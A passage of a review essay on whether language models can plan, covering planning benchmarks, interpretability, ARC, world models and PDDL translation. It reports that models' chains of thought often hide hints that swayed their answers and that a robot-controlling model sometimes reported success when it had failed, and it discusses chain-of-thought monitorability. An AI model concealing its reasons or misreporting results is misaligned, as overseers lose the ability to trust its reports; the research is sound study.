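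Experiments on combining skills give this idea mixed support. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues report that a model that already knew two invented operations on strings of text learned, through reinforcement learning, to apply one to the output of the other. They report that it could then handle longer combinations than it had trained on. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a generalisation of the Game of 24 in which the target and the quantity of numbers vary. Trained models solved problems with more numbers and with unfamiliar arrangements of operations, but kept struggling with some lopsided arrangements.

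In *OMEGA* (2025), however, training on separate maths skills greatly improved those skills but often failed to help with problems that combined them. On problems that needed a different kind of solution, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. The choice of training problems may explain part of the disagreement. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks carries over to the separate skills, but practice on separate skills may not be enough for the combinations. If so, a model needs to train on problems that require planning, since practising the individual steps won't necessarily teach it to plan.

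Researchers have also looked inside the trained networks, with conflicting results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no detectable connection with reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end, and presents them as signs of new ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both could be right, because a model may learn new ways of directing its reasoning and still detect arithmetic errors as it did before.

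Together, these studies make it likely that reinforcement learning on checked answers mostly selects, sharpens and combines abilities the model already has. That can still produce a much better planner. A base model that finds a good plan once in 200 attempts is of little use unless something can recognise that plan, whereas a trained model may produce it on the first attempt. But most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would take a model beyond what its base model can do, and suggested that letting models interact with an environment over many turns might help.

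### Plans inside the network

A model can also plan without writing the plan down. The evidence comes from experiments that read a model's activations and then alter them to see whether its behaviour changes. Altering them matters because activations can contain information that the model never uses.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Erik Jenner and colleagues, 2024) studied how Leela Chess Zero's network chooses a move in one forward pass, without search. It used puzzles in which the winning line requires a particular follow-up after the opponent's reply. Disturbing the network's activations for the square where that later move would land impaired its choice of the first move unusually badly. A simple probe (a small program trained to read information from activations) could also predict the later move with 92 per cent accuracy. The network was therefore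 looking ahead, using information about its own later move to choose the first one. The study used puzzles that this network solved and a weaker network found hard, so it does not show how often the network looks ahead.

Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found more complete plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had learned by trial and error, with no world model or search program. The researchers could read from its activations the direction in which it expected to push a box from each square, and so reconstruct its intended routes. The agent built these routes from both the boxes and the targets, and revised them when they hit an obstacle. When the researchers edited the routes in its activations,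 it tended to follow the edited ones. Its network was recurrent (it ran the same layers several times before each move), and extra runs before the first move improved its plans. An ordinary transformer can't run its layers again without producing another token.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a modest form of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. Before the model began the second line, its activations represented candidate endings such as "rabbit", and it then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. A model that predicts one token at a time can therefore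 still choose how a line will end before writing it.

These results show that neural networks can plan without a search program attached. But the plans cover only a few chess moves or a line of verse, except in Sokoban, where the agent had a recurrent network and was trained on that one game.

### The four-in-a-row experiment

Reasoning models often write what looks like a much longer search, naming a move, the opponent's likely reply and their own answer to it. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this writing affects the move a model chooses. They used four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4 × 9 board and the first to get four in a line wins. Models are less likely to have memorised good play in this game than in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues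 (2023) also used it to study human planning in detail.

The tournament had 27 entrants, including a few models entered at two levels of reasoning effort. Each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google provided only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covered the 14 entrants with complete reasoning traces, or chains of thought. These entrants produced 9,696 traces. GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree of the moves it considered. On 140 traces that a person had also converted, GPT-5's tree matched the person's exactly in 75 per cent of cases and usually differed by one move in the rest.

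Models that wrote larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote larger trees and won more at high reasoning effort than at medium, though its weights were the same. Chen, Li and colleagues take this as evidence that more search caused the improvement, but higher effort may also have given the model more time to read the board correctly.

The trees were shallow: the deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies (a ply is one move by one player), and the averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Van Opheusden and colleagues had estimated that people look 4 to 6 plies ahead in this game, and further as they improve. Models that considered more first moves tended to win more often. Once the researchers controlled for this breadth, they detected no connection between depth and winning.

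They then tested whether the deeper parts of the trees helped to predict the models' moves. They scored boards with a formula that counts each side's unblocked lines of two, three and four and gives credit for pieces near the centre. The full-tree version applies the formula to the positions at the ends of the tree and works backwards, assuming that each player will choose the best move. The "myopic" version applies it to the board immediately after each first move and ignores everything deeper.

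Suppose a language model considers moves A and B. The board after A scores 5, but the trace contains a reply that would reduce this to −3. The board after B scores 2, and the trace contains no moves after it. The full-tree version counts the reply and predicts B, while the myopic version ignores it and predicts A. The myopic version predicted moves better for every language model. When the two versions disagreed and one was right, the myopic version was right 1,236 times and the full-tree version 512 times. A third version could give the deeper positions any weight from none to full, and the best-fitting weight for every language model was close to none. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found the opposite for people, whose moves a model with tree search predicted better.

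A good prediction doesn't show what caused the move, so the researchers also removed paragraphs from the reasoning traces of three models. They had each model continue from what was left and recorded how often it chose a different move.

| What the researchers left out | Share of moves that changed, in the three models |
|---|---:|
| The final decision only | 0.0 to 2.1% |
| The final decision and all discussion of the largest rejected option | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
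| The final decision and all discussion of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, but with paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences put back | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but with the paragraphs on deeper play put back as well | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The discussion of the chosen move mattered, since removing it changed up to 60 per cent of moves. The deeper analysis made almost no difference once the shallow paragraphs were restored.

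This test could miss some effects of looking further ahead, because a paragraph about a move's immediate consequences can also contain a verdict, such as "so this move is strong", that the model reached by considering later moves. Removing the deeper paragraphs would then leave their conclusion in place. This objection applies less easily to the prediction test, in which the deeper positions also failed to help. But the scoring formula may not match how the models evaluate a position, and errors in it could hide some use of deeper play. The researchers repeated the comparison with different features in the formula and got the same result.

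Chen, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one game, and that they read the models' search depth from text while van Opheusden and colleagues inferred people's from their moves. The comparison between 1.78 plies and 4 to 6 is therefore rough. The study also excluded models with hidden reasoning, which left out many of the strongest entrants, and all 27 models it included were older than the leading models of autumn 2026. Google DeepMind's board-game model MAV did choose better moves when it wrote larger trees, but it had been trained on examples of how to use a tree.

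The researchers suggest that models may ignore the lines of play they write out because transformers are bad at carrying values back through a tree spread over a long text, or because the models have learned to respond to obvious threats instead. Ignoring deep lines may even be sensible if a model often loses track of the board after three imagined moves, since its judgement of the resulting position would be unreliable. Outcome rewards also do little to remove reasoning that does no harm. The researchers propose rewarding models for using their deeper analysis, which would require a way to detect when they use it.

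### Whether the text shows the reasoning

The four-in-a-row result belongs to a wider debate over whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produces the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that an expert favoured a particular answer. When the models changed their answers to follow a hint, R1 mentioned the hint only 39 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 25 per cent. Their chains of thought often gave other reasons for the answer. A chain of thought that looks like careful planning is therefore weak evidence that the model planned, and the rhyming experiment shows that a model can also plan without writing the plan down.

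Tomek Korbak and colleagues (2025) give the main reply in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. When a task is too long for a single forward pass, a transformer has to use its written text as working memory, so at least some of the necessary computation must pass through that text. Merrill and Sabharwal's results support this for problems that need many successive steps. Following a hint doesn't need many steps, since a model can do it in one pass and then write any justification. Choosing a reasonable move in four-in-a-row may not need many either, which would explain why the models could do without their deeper analysis.

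The reply has a limit, because the theorems require the model to write tokens, but not tokens that people can understand. In the Turing machine construction, the tokens encode the machine's steps. Ordinary training on human text encourages readable reasoning, and DeepSeek deliberately encouraged it in its extra training for R1, but rewarding only the final answer doesn't require it.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how outcome rewards affect whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought and whether another model can check the answer from that chain. On advanced geometry problems, training tended to improve both, because the models wrote out intermediate calculations and used them. This did not happen on every task. The improvements tended to be larger where training had made the chains longer, which fits the argument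 that models rely on their written steps when a problem needs many of them.

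## What planning and puzzle benchmarks show

A language model's chain of thought is weak evidence of how it chose a plan, but a program can check whether the plan reaches the goal. Researchers have therefore tested models on planning problems and puzzles with exact rules, usually without tools. A model without tools can't call a search program, so its results bear directly on the claim that training alone can produce planning.

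### PlanBench and the disguised names

Kambhampati's group released the best-known early test, *PlanBench* (2022). Its main set has 600 Blocksworld problems, which involve three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 steps to solve. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600.

In the group's disguised version, the prompt still states all the rules, but picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast" and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The renaming makes no difference to a classical planner. GPT-4 solved one of the disguised problems, and none when the names were random. It had evidently relied on its familiarity with stacking blocks, since it could rarely work out a plan from the rules alone.

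OpenAI's o1 did much better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that an early version solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. The group had already published those disguises, so o1's training data might have included them. When the names were replaced with new random strings, it solved 37.3 per cent, while earlier models had solved none. It was also much slower than the classical planner Fast Downward. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Fast Downward solved all 600 disguised problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1 took about 82 seconds each and solved roughly two in five.

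### Competition problems without a search program

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models much larger problems than those with five blocks. Their 2026 revision includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all, to reduce the risk that the models had seen them in training. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

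Each model received the rules and the problem in the formal language that planners use, along with two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and the program VAL checked whether its plan worked. Three classical planners served as the comparison, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 planning competition.

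Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems and GPT-5 solved 205. Among the planners, Scorpion Maidu solved 234, DecStar 227 and LAMA 204. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini's total fell to 231 and GPT-5's to 152, while the planners' totals stayed the same.

| Domain (45 problems each) | Best of the three planners | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
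|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocksworld (restack blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 31 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (paint floor tiles with robots) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (collect samples on a planet) | 34 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (push boxes onto targets) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
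| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | 38 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |

Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu is small and rests on a single attempt at each problem. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would solve 253 problems, eight more than Gemini solved. The result is better described as Gemini catching up with the planners than beating them.

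Even so, this is the strongest result so far against the view that language models need a planner attached. Gemini solved about as many problems as the classical planners, which are explicit search programs, without having such a program itself. GPT-3.5 had solved none of the 360, and GPT-4.1 had solved 20 with ordinary names and none with random ones. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 probably did so much better than GPT-4.1 because it was trained on problems that require reasoning.

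The models did not necessarily search, even in their chains of thought. In Blocksworld, Gemini often unstacked every block onto the table and then built the goal from scratch. This method wastes moves, but it always works and requires almost no comparison of alternatives. Success with it shows that a model can carry out hundreds of steps without error, which earlier models could not do, but it is little evidence that the model can find a plan among many possibilities.

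The planners lead most clearly in Rovers, Sokoban and Miconic. Their lead in Sokoban is unsurprising, because no simple strategy reliably produces plans there. Miconic does have a simple strategy, since a lift can always fetch the passengers one at a time. It is probably hard for language models because the plans are long, with LAMA's longest reaching 1,438 steps. Length doesn't always prevent success, though, as GPT-5 wrote one valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps.

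The random names did not always hide the domain. Gemini's visible reasoning shows that it regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, identifying Sokoban, for instance, from a grid with things to push. It may then have drawn on similar problems from its training. But it never recognised the other four domains, and it solved only seven fewer problems in those with random names than with ordinary ones, the same net loss as in the four it did recognise. Recognition therefore explains little of its success, and Gemini shows little of GPT-4's near-total dependence on familiar names. Some dependence remains, because Gemini wrote much more reasoning when the names were random and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens.

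The planners needed far less computation. They run on one processor core and typically finish within seconds. DeepSeek's R1, which solved 157 problems, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory just to load. The test also accepted any valid plan, not just the shortest. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage at it.

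### Losing track of the board

In November 2025, Charles Schepanowski and Charles Ling reported much worse results on a simpler problem, the 8-puzzle. The player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 grid with one gap until the numbers are in order. The puzzle has only 181,440 solvable positions, none more than 31 moves from the goal, so an ordinary search program can solve any of them.

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* tested four models on the same 50 random sliding-tile puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking solved 30 per cent of them when its prompt included worked examples of a search, and fewer with simpler prompts. GPT-5-mini solved at most 8 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B solved none. The models often lost track of the board and tried to move a tile that was not next to the gap.

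GPT-5-Thinking reached 68 per cent when it had up to three more attempts, a description of its last mistake and the length of the shortest solution. Its successes took an average of 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens each. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini rose to 18 per cent, and they did as well when they continued from the last valid position without feedback.

The researchers then tried to separate planning from keeping track of the board. A program showed the model the current position and the legal moves, the model chose one, and the program updated the board. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time, which ended the run, and GPT-5-mini usually moved aimlessly until it reached the 50-move limit.

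Schepanowski and Ling interpret this as a failure of planning, but their set-up makes that hard to establish. Each request showed only the present board, the legal moves and the previous move, and the model had to reply with a single number. It could not see which earlier positions to avoid, or carry a plan from one request to the next. A model that worked out a complete solution each time would not have needed memory, so the zeros suggest that these models chose moves by a rough impression of progress. But the test gives little evidence about a model that can keep its working.

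The four models also predate Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161, so the 8-puzzle result is a poor guide to what newer models can do.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple released in June 2025, had already drawn much wider attention to failures of this kind. It used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

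"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with similar models that lacked long reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although most were far below their token limits. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a plan even when they were given one.

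In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argues that the models had run into output limits. At ten tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit allows solutions for about 12 disks. This explains failures on larger puzzles but, as Lawsen acknowledges, not a collapse at eight disks. Lawsen suggests that models instead chose to cut their answers short, and cites one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

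In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and reported where the errors occurred. The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, but the first illegal move typically came around move 40, well before length could have stopped the models.

In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) point out that a small chance of error on each move compounds over such long solutions. If the first error comes at about move 40 on average, each move is right about 97.5 per cent of the time, and the model will get all 255 moves right about once in 600 attempts. A sudden collapse can therefore happen without a special limit on reasoning.

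But the error rate varied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, though the same procedure solves both puzzles.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-length explanation directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, continuing each time from the resulting position. Each answer was short, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with as few as four disks and often moving the same disks back and forth.

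The critics were clearly right about another of the puzzles. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Shojaee and colleagues had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are impossible to solve, and had counted them all as failures by the models. They removed these cases but pointed out that most models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

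When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the River Crossing puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version takes almost 200 crossings but little thought, because one pair can ferry each of the others over in turn. The model had far more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. Solution length is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle needs, as Lawsen had also argued. A short River Crossing puzzle may require more search than the Tower of Hanoi, which has a long but mechanical solution.

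The paper's main finding still holds for the models it tested, but it mostly concerns how accurately models carry out long procedures. It does not show a permanent limit, because in later tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the strongest models wrote valid plans of several hundred steps.

### Models that write the search program

A model with tools can write a program to carry out the steps. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They very often succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for a firm figure. Because the solution is in many textbooks, this shows that the models knew the procedure and could express it, but not that they could have discovered it.

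Khan and colleagues found that, without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed River Crossing with five pairs and a boat for three, and in some conversations labelled such solvable puzzles impossible. With a Python interpreter, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved the puzzles with up to five pairs, typically by writing a breadth-first search, which examines every position reachable in one move, then in two, and so on. With 20 pairs, both models rejected that method as too slow. GPT-4o carried out a faulty shortcut without detecting the fault. o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but it simulated the plan, detected the failure and switched to a method that worked. The comparison covers only one puzzle, and the two models differ in more than their reasoning training.

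Shojaee and colleagues object that a test with tools no longer measures the model's own reasoning. That is fair if the goal is to judge what is inside the model. But if the question is whether planning has to come from a separately designed component, it matters a good deal that a model can write its own search program when it needs one.

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) instead had an existing planner do the searching and a language model write the planner's heuristic, the function that estimates how far each state is from the goal. For each domain, the model received the rules and a few examples and wrote 25 candidate heuristics in Python. The researchers tried all of them on training problems and kept the one that solved the most.

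For each block named in the goal that is in the wrong place, the heuristic that R1 wrote for Blocksworld adds 1 to its estimate, plus 2 for every block above it. The planner always extends the state with the lowest estimate. Writing a heuristic is a safer job for a language model than judging finished plans. A bad heuristic can slow the search or prevent it from finishing in time, but it can't produce an invalid plan, because the planner applies the rules itself.

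R1's heuristics solved 373 of 720 larger problems from the same eight competition domains. FF, the best-known traditional heuristic, solved 243 in the same planner, which is slow and was written in Python for teaching. In Fast Downward, a much faster planner, the best traditional heuristic solved 324, and a method that learned heuristics from training problems solved 371. Generating all the heuristics for the study cost about $7. Each heuristic works for a whole domain, so solving another problem in that domain requires no further calls to the model. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) reports that a similar method often matches the best planners on problems with numerical quantities.

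These heuristics also fill the gap that Sharon found in earlier systems, because they calculate their estimates from the rules of the task.

Because Corrêa and colleagues' two studies used the same eight domains and similar ranges of difficulty, they allow a rough comparison of R1 with and without a search program. R1 solved 44 per cent of the problems when it wrote the plans itself and 52 per cent when it wrote heuristics for the planner. (The problems were not identical, and DeepSeek may have updated the model in between.) The difference varied greatly by domain:

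| Domain | R1 writes the plan | R1 writes the heuristic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blocksworld | 42% | 73% |
| Childsnack | 73% | 24% |
| Floortile | 11% | 4% |
| Miconic | 60% | 100% |
| Rovers | 20% | 36% |
| Sokoban | 22% | 33% |
| Spanner | 84% | 78% |
| Transport | 36% | 66% |

Search did better than R1's own plans in five domains and worse in three. In Childsnack, R1 probably found a repetitive routine that it could follow to the end, while the planner had to work through a very large number of equivalent ways to hand out sandwiches. Search therefore does not always improve results, even for a model that plans only moderately well, but it takes far less computation once the heuristic exists.

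### Puzzles whose rules the solver must discover

All these problems come with their rules, but in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, the solver has to infer them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule, such as "fill every closed shape", turns the first grid into the second. The solver then has to apply that rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should be of little use.

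In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle. His system ran the programs on the example grids, had GPT-4o revise the most promising ones, and chose answers from the programs that reproduced the examples. It scored 50 per cent on a public test set and 43 per cent on puzzles that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, keeps unpublished. GPT-4o answering directly scored 5 per cent on the unpublished puzzles.

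This is one of the clearest cases of search adding an ability, because the model's weights stayed the same. But the example grids let the system check programs almost exactly, which few tasks allow, and generating 8,000 programs takes far more computation than generating one answer. The search also could only find rules that GPT-4o could write as programs.

Reasoning models soon overtook it. In December 2024, ARC Prize verified a score of 75.7 per cent for a preview of OpenAI's o3, and 87.5 per cent when it used about 172 times as much computation. These scores do not cleanly separate the effect of reasoning from that of search, because o3 produced 6 samples per puzzle in the first setting and 1,024 in the second.

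ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind, followed in March 2025, and the reasoning models of the time scored in the low single digits. In January 2026, Johan Land reached a verified 72.9 per cent with a system that generated candidate answers in several ways and chose among them, at about $39 per puzzle. The system relied mainly on GPT-5.2, whose strongest version had scored about 54 per cent by itself. A month later, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.1 per cent without such a system, at about a dollar per puzzle.

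On both versions of ARC, a program built around an existing model raised that model's score substantially, and within months a newer model did better without the program. Search may have contributed to the newer models' gains if developers trained them on solutions that search had found, as AlphaZero's network learned from its own tree search. ARC also became a well-known target, so developers could train models on many similar puzzles. A high score in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that a model can handle new kinds of problems than the same score would have been in 2019.

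## Agents that must predict the consequences of their actions

ARC's puzzles come with examples of the rule at work, but a program that books travel, repairs software or moves a robot around a kitchen gets no complete list of what each action will do. It also can't always undo an action. For example, it can't safely press a "confirm purchase" button to find out what the button does, so it has to predict the result first. More search can't make up for a bad prediction, because the program will find plans that work only if the prediction is right.

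### Planning, acting and planning again

Planning with a world model has a standard form. Call the state at step *t* s(t), the action a(t), the world model f and the cost of being in a state c. The planner chooses the sequence of actions that minimises

c(s(1)) + c(s(2)) + … + c(s(T)), where s(t + 1) = f(s(t), a(t))

The agent starts from the current state, applies its model f once per action to predict T steps ahead, and adds up the costs of the predicted states. It then takes only the first action, observes the state that actually results, and plans again from there. Engineers call this model predictive control and have run chemical plants this way for decades.

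Suppose a truck in Calais has to reach London as quickly as possible. The world model predicts three hours by ferry and four by rail tunnel, so the planner chooses the ferry. At the port, the driver learns that the next two sailings are cancelled. A planner that replans from this new state will switch to the tunnel, so the bad prediction wastes only the short drive to the port and, if the ferry ticket was non-refundable, the price of the ticket.

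Replanning also reduces how accurate f has to be. If f predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, a 20-step prediction will be entirely correct only about 36 per cent of the time. A program that carries out the whole plan without checking the results depends on all 20 predictions. If it instead observes the new state and replans after every action, it uses the later predictions only to choose the next action, and it can often choose well even if they are partly wrong. But it can't recover from a mistake that makes the goal unreachable, such as pushing a Sokoban box into a corner, so it has to foresee at least those mistakes.

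The remaining difficulty is obtaining f. A developer can train a separate network to predict the consequences of actions, ask a language model to predict them, or have a language model write the rules for a conventional planner.

### Learning to predict abstract states

MuZero learned its own f for board games and Atari. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed learning one for the everyday world, mainly from video. He argued that a system should not try to predict every detail of what it will see. A system driving a car towards a junction must predict where the other cars will be, but the movement of each leaf on the trees is unpredictable and irrelevant.

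His design therefore turns each observation into a list of numbers, an abstract state, and trains a predictor to predict a later state from the present one. A system could make this prediction trivial by giving every observation the same numbers, so the training also has to make it give different observations different numbers. To plan, one part of the system proposes a sequence of actions, the predictor works out the abstract states that would follow, and another part scores those states. Because the predictor is a neural network, the system can calculate how a small change to each action would change the score and adjust the actions to improve it, without listing all the alternatives.

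LeCun proposed this as an alternative to language models, which he thinks cannot reach human-level intelligence. He objects that text leaves out most of what animals and young children learn by watching and handling things, that a language model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token, and that its errors accumulate as it writes. Chains of thought largely answer the objection about fixed computation. The objection about text is harder to settle, partly because developers now train many language models on images and other data as well.

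In 2025, Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned abstract states from internet video. After further training on a small amount of robot data, it could plan short robot-arm movements, such as picking up an object and putting it down, to reach a goal shown as an image. This supports LeCun's proposal for robots, but it doesn't show that language models can't predict consequences in other settings. Software agents built on language models handle far longer tasks than these arm movements.

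### The language model as its own simulator

Language models are trained on many descriptions of what happens when people do things, so a program can use one to predict the consequences of an action. RAP did this for problems about rearranging blocks, and WebDreamer, a web agent introduced in 2024, does it for websites. Before clicking anything, WebDreamer has a language model describe what each candidate click would probably lead to. It then scores the descriptions and carries out the most promising action.

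Earlier that year, Jing Yu Koh and colleagues had taken the opposite approach, with a web agent that runs a tree search on the real pages. It follows a link to see what happens, then can return to an earlier page and try another. The agent observes the results of its actions instead of predicting them, but every branch takes time to load, and returning to an earlier page doesn't cancel an order that the agent has placed. Imagined clicks have no such side effects, but the model may imagine a page that doesn't exist. Both systems did better than the same models acting without looking ahead.

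A language model can probably simulate a situation better when the relevant state fits into text. A Blocksworld state fits on one line. A web page may take thousands of tokens, and some of the relevant state, such as whether another customer has just bought the last ticket, doesn't appear on the page. If a program considers five actions at each of three steps, and the model describes each resulting page in 2,000 tokens, a single decision requires 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 descriptions, or 310,000 tokens. Shorter descriptions would reduce this total but might omit important details, such as a ticked box that adds travel insurance.

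A software project is a much better fit, because its code is already text. Agents can also run the code to see what a change does, so they need to predict fewer consequences. This may be a large part of why they have progressed so much in programming.

*From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) put a language model in charge of a simulated household robot and gave it tasks such as placing a mug, a box and a cube on a set of shelves. The model could call tools to look around, move, grab and place. Each tool returned a text message, such as a report that a shelf was already occupied. The program kept no separate record of the world, so the model had to keep track of every change itself, as it did in the 8-puzzle. The model sometimes replanned after a failure, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

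The robot completed structured tasks, but the model sometimes reported success when it had failed. These false reports matter more than ordinary mistakes because the agent stops observing and replanning after it reports that a task is finished. The setup also made the tasks easier for the language model. Shaji and colleagues had converted the state into text in advance, and the simulator supplied the names and positions of nearby objects, so the model didn't have to recognise anything from a camera. The arm could also "grab" an object just by getting close to it.

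### Writing the rules for a planner

A language model can also write f down once, in a form that a classical planner can use, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL domain file lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. LLM+P, a 2023 system, had a language model translate a problem from ordinary language into a problem file, then gave the file to a planner. A person still had to write the domain file, so the language model did not supply the world model.

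Language models now translate everyday-language goals into formal ones fairly reliably. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals that staff at a company that tests video games had written in everyday language. The models handled 92 to 96 per cent correctly. Half of the goals were impossible to express with the rules provided, so the correct response was to refuse, but each model wrote a formal goal for two to four of these 45. Such errors are easy to miss because the planner will return a valid plan for something the user did not ask for.

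Writing the domain file is harder, and Balyo and colleagues thought it still needed an expert. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) tried to do without one. Their system gives a language model an ordinary description of the task that names the actions but leaves out their preconditions and effects. The model writes both files, runs a syntax checker and the planner Fast Downward, and revises the files for up to 50 rounds. It can also call a critic, a language model prompted separately to compare the resulting plan with the original description.

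One test domain shows why the critic matters. A robot has to move coloured rings between pegs, and the description doesn't mention that a ring can't move while another lies on top of it. Language models often leave this precondition out of the file. The planner then produces a plan that is valid for the file but pulls a ring out from the bottom of a stack. The system solved 93 per cent of these problems with the critic and 40 per cent without it.

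Using DeepSeek v4 Flash, PDDLCoder solved 95 of 106 problems, as confirmed afterwards by a simulator it had no access to. The same model solved 79 when it wrote plans directly in a chain of thought. Most of the gain came from one domain, satellites, where the success rate rose from 56 to 94 per cent. The planner also helped on larger problems, since direct planning failed on every problem with more than 100 objects.

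But PDDLCoder read and wrote about 206,000 tokens per problem, about 20 times as many as the chain of thought. Laule and colleagues did not test the model alone with the same number of tokens, and they ran each configuration only once. Without the critic, PDDLCoder solved 73 problems, fewer than direct planning did. Using a planner therefore moves the language model's errors from the plan to the rules, which still have to be checked.

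### How errors accumulate

LeCun's argument about accumulating errors applies to all these systems. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still right is (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. By the same formula, the worker in the first section, who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps.

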